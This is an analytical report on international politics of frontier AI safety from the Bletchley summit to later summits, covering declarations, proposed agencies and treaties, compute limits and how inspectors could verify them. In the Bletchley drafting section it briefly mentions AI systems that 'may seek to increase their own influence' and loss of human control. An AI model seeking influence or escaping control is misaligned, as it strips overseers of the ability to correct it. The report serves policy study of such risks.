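# International political support for AI safety from the Bletchley summit to the Paris summit

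## The summits, the terms and the two explanations

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence. The series began with a focus on safety, including how states could work together to prevent harm from people misusing or losing control of frontier AI. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the first summit, in Britain, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Fifteen months later, in Paris, the hosts had shifted the focus to investment and adoption, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement.

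This may be a loss of political support for AI safety, but it is not entirely clear what governments had been supporting.

### The summits in order

Four summits have taken place and a fifth has a date.

- Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023: the hosts wanted to consider the risks of AI, especially at the frontier, and to discuss how internationally coordinated action could reduce them, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).
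- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024: this meeting continued the work on safety, and AI companies signed a commitment on frontier AI there, as a Washington think tank recounts in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.
- Paris, 10–11 February 2025: France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to promote the adoption of AI and investment in it.
- New Delhi, February 2026: India's AI Impact Summit was for agreeing shared priorities on developing AI and spreading its benefits widely, by the account in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).
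- Geneva, 21–22 June 2027: Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and wants to pursue both prosperity and safe use, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Britain capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, while France received more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which CSIS thought made consensus much harder to reach. The declarations drew 29 signatories at Bletchley (28 countries and the EU), 11 at Seoul and 61 at Paris. The New Delhi declaration initially had 88 (86 countries and two international organisations). After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the United Nations and elsewhere, but India and Switzerland have continued the series.

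### What a summit declaration is in law

A treaty creates rights and obligations under international law, but a summit declaration ordinarily does not, so a government that ignores a declaration breaks no law. Whether a text is binding depends on what the participants intended. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is drafting conclusions on non-binding agreements, and the chair of its drafting committee presented five of them in June 2026 (Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*). The committee defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations. A document's title is not decisive, since a court may read the rest of a memorandum of understanding and find it binding. An express statement that the text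 is not binding is "normally sufficient", though other clauses can contradict it.

Non-binding instruments can still carry significant moral and political incentives to comply, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. Members of Fife's committee added that lawyers may later use such a text to interpret a treaty. But a summit declaration remains a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by a state or a company that no court or treaty body can enforce.

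An international agreement can be detailed without being legally binding, so it would be too quick to conclude that the summits achieved little because their texts were not binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international agreements on three scales: obligation (whether the rules legally bind the parties), precision (whether the rules define the conduct they require) and delegation (whether a third party can interpret and apply them). An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments were general or only encouraged action. Governments at Bletchley or Seoul could therefore have put a detailed plan into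 a non-binding text if they had had one.

### Why a few states matter more than the count

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University (Stanford HAI, 2026), found that advanced model development and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a small number of countries. The technology news site The Next Web (2026) reported that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30, and that private AI investment that year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so frontier development is probably more concentrated than these counts suggest.

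If these two states refused a limit on frontier AI, most of the leading developers would be outside it, even if a hundred other states accepted it. Political scientists use the term "veto players" for actors who must agree to any change, or at least be indifferent to it. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) applies the idea to decision makers within a country, but it carries over to states well enough. On this view, the missing American signature at Paris matters more than most of the 61 that France collected.

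Treaty drafters have faced the same difficulty before, and one answer is to consider the ratifying states' share of the regulated activity as well as their number. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications to enter into force, from states representing at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986 (Article 16, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The United States, a clear veto player, ratified in April 1988, and the protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989. A similar clause for AI might count computing capacity or leading developers.

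However, support from the states that matter is not enough if they agree to very little. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the text contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

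### Two explanations

There are two explanations for what happened between the Bletchley and Paris summits. The first is that governments supported workable proposals for international control of frontier AI, then stopped supporting them. The second is that governments had only ever agreed on general wording, so there was no design to abandon.

If the first explanation is right, the plans already exist, and the remaining task is mostly the political one of persuading governments to return to them. If the second is right, a friendlier administration in Washington would help less than people expect, because there would be nothing ready for it to sign when it took office.

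Telling the two explanations apart requires a standard for what counts as a working design. A working design specifies who is bound, what they must do, who verifies compliance, and what happens after a breach. For frontier AI, an agreement might bind every state, or only states with companies that train models above a certain size. It might impose a duty to withhold any model that reaches a stated level of capability. Verification might fall to an international inspectorate, to national bodies that accept one another's results, or to the parties themselves. A breach could lead to anything from a public finding to the loss of access to advanced chips. "States should cooperate to make AI safe" is not a working design, because it names some parties but leaves the other three elements open.

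This standard differs from the scales that Abbott and colleagues use. It requires some consequence after a breach, though not necessarily a coercive one, but it does not require legal force. It also does not require a third party to do the checking, because Abbott and colleagues class the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as binding and precise but low on delegation, and it would be odd to say that those treaties had no working design.

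An agreed design is a working design that the states that need to take part have accepted, above all those that host the leading AI developers. A scholar can write a working design quickly and without any government's agreement.

### The test applied to the ozone treaties

The Vienna Convention of 1985 fails at the second part. It provides for cooperation on monitoring, research and data exchange but imposes no duty to reduce anything, as the history in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) explains. The Montreal Protocol does much better. It required each party to hold its consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998, with a ten-year delay for developing countries that used little. Each party also had to send yearly data to a secretariat. The 1987 text did not set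 out a procedure for breaches and promised only that the parties would consider and approve one at their first meeting. They adopted one in 1992. Under the revised version in the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a committee of ten parties examines suspected breaches and reports to the full meeting, which may call for steps to restore compliance, including help for the party at fault. These powers are mild, and the committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, but the procedure does meet the fourth part.

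The 1987 protocol was incomplete by a strict reading, but it would have been wrong to dismiss it for that reason. An AI proposal that leaves one of its four parts open, but says when the parties will settle it, should likewise get credit for the other three.

The example also shows that a vague first text proves little about what will follow. The Montreal Protocol came thirty months after the Vienna Convention. Paris came only fifteen months after Bletchley, so there may not yet have been time to produce a design. That explanation is weaker by December 2026, thirty-seven months after Bletchley. The comparison is rough, though, because the ozone negotiators had been at work since 1981.

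### Separating will from design

Political will is harder to define. Post and colleagues quote Hammergren, who called it "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon". Their own definition has four components: a sufficient set of decision makers must share an understanding of a particular problem on the formal agenda and be committed to a solution that they all recognise and that could work. This definition is sensible for predicting whether a policy will pass, but awkward here because its last component, the solution, is itself a design. Governments with no shared design would lack political will by definition, and the two explanations would no longer be distinct.

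From here on, "political will" means only the readiness of governments to accept the drawbacks of an agreement, such as limits on their own companies.

Even in the narrower sense, political will and design affect each other. The UK government's *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on why reforms stall, recommends treating a failure to act as a collective action problem, in which each party holds back because it cannot count on the others. A government might be ready to restrain its own developers if rival states did the same and it could check that they had. Until someone offers it a design that includes verification, that government will behave just like one with no interest in restraint, so its refusal to act alone is poor evidence that it lacks will.

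### What the evidence would have to look like

The first explanation requires that governments hosting leading developers backed a proposal with all or most of the four parts, then withdrew from it. Their backing must have involved some burden, whether giving negotiators a mandate, funding the body that would do the checking, or accepting a limit on their own companies. A complete draft treaty that no government took up would not count, however good the draft. Signatures on declarations would not count either. If signing a text commits a government to nothing, its decision to sign or refuse shows little about the burdens it would accept.

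If the second explanation is right, official texts should be about equally general before and after February 2025, and diplomats should have argued over themes and phrasing without ever reaching inspections or penalties. This explanation would be stronger if governments had meanwhile spent substantial sums on testing models or passed binding domestic rules for developers, because that would suggest they had some political will but no common design to support.

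A third possibility is that governments had neither an agreed design nor the willingness to make the sacrifices it would require. They may have spoken warmly in 2023 because doing so required little of them. The signs would be that governments resisted any form of limit on their own companies and took little action at home. In that case, neither a better draft nor greater political willingness would be enough on its own.

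The answer may also differ between proposals. Governments may have dropped a modest arrangement that was working and never come close to agreeing on the ambitious ones, and a verdict on the whole period has to allow for that.

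## Designs for an international AI agency or treaty

Company executives and researchers began writing detailed designs for controlling frontier AI about six months before the Bletchley summit, and no government has adopted one. The AI treaty that governments opened for signature through the Council of Europe is about human rights and puts no limit on the most capable models.

### The atomic agency as a model

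In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI called for an international authority to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in most fields. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) modelled the authority on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies might begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then write it into law. Smaller models would need no licences or audits.

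The short post does not give a figure for the threshold, say which states would have to join, or set any consequence for turning inspectors away. It has two of the four parts of a working design, an inspector and a rough idea of who would be bound. The executives also suggested two alternatives, a joint project run by major governments and an agreed limit on how fast capabilities could grow each year, so they seem to have wanted to start a discussion rather than settle one.

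In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but he added that "only member states can create it", as Global News reported. He could appoint advisers himself, and later did so, according to the United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also supported the idea of an agency and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Of these statements, Sunak's came closest to a government backing an agency, but it did not commit Britain to anything, and the agency had hardly been designed.

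The comparison with the IAEA is also flawed because an AI agency would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, above all the United States and China. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that IAEA inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty check the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers therefore accepted a system that mostly inspects other countries.

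Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, looked at the question more systematically. The authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and they described four possible institutions:

- a commission to build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities, rather like the panel that the United Nations later created;
- a governance organisation to set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
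- a partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI;
- a joint research project on safety.

Only the governance organisation would regulate anyone. Ho and colleagues described several ways it could monitor compliance, without choosing among them. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or an outside body could review their regulators. The most intrusive option would have inspectors look for large data centres and visit them. They acknowledged the difficulties. Negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on any for the Biological Weapons Convention. This paper also fails the four-part test, but it was meant as a survey of options and is useful as one.

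### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues did choose. Their report appeared in August 2023, and its authors included academics and two Microsoft employees. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge whether a country regulates its AI companies properly and leave the companies themselves to national regulators. It would work roughly like this:

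1. A first group of states founds the organisation and agrees on minimum safety standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In the authors' example, the law requires a licence to develop or deploy any model whose training takes more than about 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Companies that train large models need a licence as well, and so do data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre may not sell computing power to an unlicensed company.
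3. The national regulator checks the companies. A state without the expertise can ask the IAIO to do the technical work.
4. The IAIO examines the state's laws and its ability to enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
5. Certified states refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries.
6. A state that lets its enforcement lapse loses its certificate, and its trade suffers.

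A stronger version makes enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a treaty violator usually hurts the states that do it, so each would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. States would therefore enforce the restrictions by default, and would have to act together to avoid doing so.

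These methods come from international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, rates countries on their financial controls, and the share of countries in compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That is encouraging, but it does not show what would happen if the country with the largest market failed to comply.

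The IAIO proposal passes the four-part test in outline. It would require certified states to license frontier development. National regulators and the IAIO would share the checking, and a state in breach would lose access to trade. The proposal leaves the safety standards for the organisation to write, and its numbers are only examples. Like the Montreal Protocol, it deserves credit for the parts it did settle. Its timetable called for a global summit to agree on milestones and for states to settle the structure of the regime within six months. Britain's summit met about ten weeks after the report came out.

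The penalty is the weak point because the threat is least credible against the two countries that matter most. A small country could hardly do without access to the main AI markets. But if the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to give up products built on American models, and few would want to. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a key state could start a cascade that reduces the strong version to the weak one or ends the regime.

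*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, deliberately leaves a second gap by excluding systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, on the ground that these need separate rules. A civilian regime would still cover a lot, because private companies do most frontier development. But a government could train a model beyond the civilian limits in a defence programme and keep its certificate.

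### A full treaty draft

By March 2025 there were enough proposals for a review article, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which also recommended a conditional treaty. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a much fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary and precedents for each. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence could plausibly lead to human extinction if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

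Any state could join the treaty, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus and could amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties, which could only make recommendations. A technical body under the council would handle daily tracking and inspection.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. For models that predate the treaty, it bans further training above 10^23 operations. A developer planning a run of more than 10^22 operations must first hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

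These limits would make it illegal to reproduce most frontier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and by the paper's count between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 by mid-2025. As a precedent, the paper cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of them.

**Chips and research.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards. The draft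 also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because these would let developers do the same work with less hardware.

**Inspections.** Besides the monitoring of declared sites, any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approved, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the requesting country and the inspected country would have to approve the inspectors.

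**Penalties.** After finding a violation, the council could order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also goes much further than most treaties by letting a party sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force if there is credible evidence that the project is trying to build superintelligence. Such action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and would normally come only after sanctions and diplomacy had failed. The attacker would have to explain publicly what would make it stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

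A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to destroy or hand over its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

Under the consensus rule, the United States and China, which both sit on the council, could each block a challenge inspection of their own territory and apparently also a finding against themselves. The penalties only partly solve this problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Their proposal would give both powers all of the technical body's information, and they expect each to gather its own intelligence as well. In practice, the two would therefore police each other largely as the United States and the Soviet Union did, backed by the threat of unilateral action. Smaller states would have no such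 veto and would be bound by rules that two countries could change.

Even so, this is a working design. The text specifies the parties, limits, checks and consequences, and leaves mostly technical detail to later annexes. It is far from being agreed, and according to the paper, the political will for it does not yet exist. The paper also sketches a slower route that starts with joint declarations, secure communication channels and confidential disclosures about powerful systems.

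Public discussion was still near the start of that route in late 2026. In September, researchers from the Brookings Institution and Fudan University proposed red lines for AI around nuclear weapons and a hotline for AI incidents. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed even these ideas, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

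### What inspectors would have to see

A limit on training compute is useful only if someone can check it. The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieve in practice) and the time they run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take about 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US rule required companies to report a training run. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

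The table extends the calculation to the MIRI limit of 10^24 and adds Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find a data centre of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | Probably fairly easy |
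| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

A limit of 10^24 is much harder to police than one of 10^26. To break the higher limit within a year, a developer needs roughly 8,000 of these chips, and intelligence agencies can probably find a site not much larger than that. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the lower limit in a month, and a declared site with 100,000 chips could break it in an afternoon. The draft gives a state 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint, so occasional visits to such a declared site would be useless, and inspectors would need to watch it all the time.

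Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and says it uses them only for inference, or running finished models for customers. From outside, inspectors can tell that the site exists and is busy, since the chips alone draw up to about 7 megawatts, but power use does not show what the chips are doing. Inside, inspectors can count the chips and check their serial numbers against the manufacturers' sales records. They then need to know what the chips have been doing for months, because a developer can pause a training run, save the half-trained model and resume later.

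Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether a site is training a large model or only running inference. The operator could declare its workloads, and the technical body could rerun some of them to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also measure network traffic, because with current methods the chips in a training run exchange far more data than chips doing inference. Or they could require slower connections between chips, so that the site could still serve customers but couldn't train a large model.

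Even if every site keeps an accurate log, someone has to add up the totals across sites and companies, and across borders if necessary. Two sites with 5,000 chips each could share a run of 10^26 operations, and each log would show only half of it.

Much of this needs no new technology. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The chip supply chain also helps because it is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. But China is developing its own suppliers, so sales records may become less complete there.

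Remote monitoring is further off. Ideally, a chip would report its own activity in a way that its owner could not fake. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated in 2024 that a version good enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the following year and kept the same estimate. They think inspectors need physical access until such chips exist.

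It is also unclear how well anyone could monitor inference. A finished model might help design its successor without a large training run, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues considered this less pressing because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to help much. That assumption is now hard to defend, since AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. An inspectorate set up today would probably have to monitor inference from the start.

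### Objections and replies

**Research on verification is at an early stage, as Scher and colleagues agree.** They propose turning chips off whenever inspectors cannot establish what they are doing, since it is fairly easy to confirm that a chip is off. This is a good technical solution, but it makes the agreement much harder to accept politically, because governments would have to idle data centres worth billions of dollars until verification methods improved. A limit of 10^26 would require fewer shutdowns, because inspectors could concentrate on a small number of very large sites, but it would also permit much more powerful models.

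**Compute is a poor proxy for danger.** A model's abilities depend on its data and training methods as well as on the number of operations used to train it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, developers could match today's 10^26-operation models with 10^24 operations in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Newer systems also gain ability by using more compute when they work on a question, which a limit on training compute does not count.

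Supporters reply that nobody has a better measure to use before training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In an emergency, they would let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately and keep them tightened for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Trager and colleagues also expect their threshold to change as algorithms improve.

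This seems a sufficient reason to begin with compute, but lowering the threshold is not a lasting solution, because each cut extends the limit to smaller clusters that are harder to find. That is largely why the MIRI draft also restricts research, though the research ban may be the hardest part to verify. Its authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for interviews, whistleblowers and resident auditors to cover many of them. They acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach unnoticed.

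A government may refuse inspection because it fears that inspectors will pass its companies' secrets to a rival, or that the rival will cheat anyway. The certification design tries to avoid the first problem by letting only the home regulator see the leading companies' methods. This would probably suit allies, but it is less convincing between the United States and China, because each would have to rely on the other's regulator to report honestly on its own national champions.

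Scher and colleagues at MIRI point instead to Cold War arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to thirteen years of inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Inspections of military data centres could be less intrusive, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. These precedents show that hostile states sometimes let each other's inspectors in. But START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and missiles, unlike AI, do not earn money. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, but argue that leaders who believed in even a 10% chance of extinction would accept them. They thought that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough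 to do so.

### The treaty that governments did sign

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ho and colleagues had listed the convention among the lawmaking efforts under way in 2023. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the EU, Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

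Unlike the summit declarations, the convention is legally binding on the states that ratify it. It covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, assess the risks of AI systems, and give people a way to complain when a system has seriously affected their rights.

The exemptions remove most of what the other designs try to control:

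- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the scope altogether.
- **Private companies.** The full obligations cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures".
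- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Private companies develop most frontier models, and they train the models before releasing them. A government could therefore comply fully with the convention without restricting any training runs.

On the four-part test, the convention makes clear that it binds the states that ratify it. Its duties are real but general, with no risk threshold for frontier AI. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors. Parties are to settle disputes about compliance by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention sets no penalty. It is much closer to the Vienna Convention on ozone than to the Montreal Protocol.

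The membership rules also suggest that the drafters were not trying to control frontier AI. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's threshold, this one depends only on the number of states, so the convention can take effect without any country that hosts a leading AI developer. China could not have signed in 2024, because signature was open only to Council members, the EU and the outside states that had helped write the text. Any other country must wait for an invitation after the convention enters into force.

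## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

While researchers were designing agencies and treaties in 2023, the British government pursued the much smaller goal of getting the leading AI powers to agree on what the risks of frontier AI were. It achieved this at Bletchley Park on 1 November, when 28 countries and the EU acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". None of them took on a specific duty to prevent it. The next day, a smaller group of governments and companies backed a plan for testing models before release. The plan was closer to a working design, but its wording was much weaker than Sunak's description of it.

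### Britain's aims

In September 2023 the UK government (2023) said that the summit would agree on practical next steps, including a roadmap for longer-term action. By late October the main aim was narrower. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak argued that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together without one, so Britain would push for the first international statement about those risks. He opposed rushing to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

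A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for it, told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

Britain also wanted to become an arbiter between the United States, China and the EU after Brexit, according to TechHQ's *To summit up*. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) reported that Sunak told his cabinet Britain was "uniquely placed" to lead the discussions because it ranked third in AI.

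### The invitation to China

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, defended the invitation to China, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the field, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. The timing was awkward. Relations with Beijing were already poor after several security disputes, and police had recently arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of breaking secrecy laws, as The Independent noted.

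Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. In a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* that some critics spoke of appeasement. Japan, the United States and the EU reportedly opposed China's attendance too, though the source is only a brief news summary, Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*.

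Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading powers. Jonathan Berry, a technology minister, added that the talks would cover safety but not innovation, which Britain would share only with allies (City A.M., *UK minister*). In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim had also seen the summit as a possibly fleeting chance to bring China into global AI governance.

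After reports that Sunak might keep Chinese officials out of half the summit, Qin An, a Chinese security expert, complained to the state-run Global Times that Western countries were forming a "small circle" of allies. Britain held one session, on testing, without China. But China took part in the first day, when its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, gave a speech, and joined a ministers' meeting on the second.

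China's reliability hardly mattered because the declaration contained very little that a state could break. Truss's objection would have been strong against a treaty.

### From the draft to the final text

Officials wrote the declaration before the delegates arrived. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Bloomberg had seen a draft dated 16 October and that the wording was due to be finished by 25 October. Some of the language changed during drafting in late October, but the discussions at Bletchley probably changed little of it, because Britain published the final text on the summit's opening day.

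| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Rank of misuse and loss of control | the "most significant" frontier risks | "substantial risks" that "may arise" |

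The important change concerns loss of control. Both versions include the concern that an AI system might pursue aims its makers did not intend, but only the draft describes a system that tries to gain influence and reduce human control. A reader of the final text could take loss of control to mean an ordinary malfunction. It is not clear who wanted the change, and Clifford declined to describe the negotiations to MPs.

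The leaked passages contained no limits, inspections or penalties, so there is no sign that negotiators started with an ambitious plan and weakened it.

### What the signatories promised

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The definition includes no figure for training compute and no test of capability, so a regulator could not use it to decide which models a rule covers. Clifford said that governments had disagreed over the definition before the process began.

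The signatories were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making disinformation worse. They accepted that harm could be deliberate or accidental, and that the most capable models are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. They also listed present-day concerns such as bias, privacy and fairness.

The Bletchley Declaration gives developers of unusually powerful AI systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems, including through testing, but it sets no standard that a model must pass. The signatories only "encourage" companies to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

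The passages on cooperation contain the strongest verb, "resolve", which occurs four times. The signatories resolve to:

- work together through existing international forums to keep AI safe;
- intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act";
- support an international network of research on frontier safety;
- keep up a global dialogue and continue the research.

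A government could do all of this by attending meetings and paying for some research. The phrase "as appropriate" lets each state decide whether to act. Most of the other verbs ("affirm", "recognise", "welcome", "note") only express an opinion. The word "must" appears once, in a clause that says safety must be considered throughout the life of a system but does not specify by whom.

The signatories also agreed that each country would build its own policies on risk, and they accepted that these might differ. They advised one another to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording that a government could cite to justify doing very little.

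### Who joined each agreement

The signatories were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

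The summit had three other results that are easy to attribute to the declaration by mistake. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) distinguishes them from the declaration.

| Result | Who joined | China |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| A scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | All the countries represented | Yes |
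| Plan for testing models before release, 2 November | Ten countries, the EU and nine companies | No |
| Further summits in South Korea and France | The participants generally | Yes, through the declaration's promise to meet again in 2024 |

The ten countries in the testing plan were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (the official statement lists Google DeepMind separately), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. No Chinese company took part.

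Clifford denied that China had refused to join the session. He told MPs that Britain had always meant to limit it to "like-minded" states, because the testing would be intrusive and the participants needed a history of cooperating on security. He also argued that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. Aaron Bell, a committee member, pointed out that this could change, and it did once Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released capable models that anyone could download. The security argument has held up better, but it meant that the summit's most practical result excluded one of the two states whose participation matters most.

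### What the United States brought

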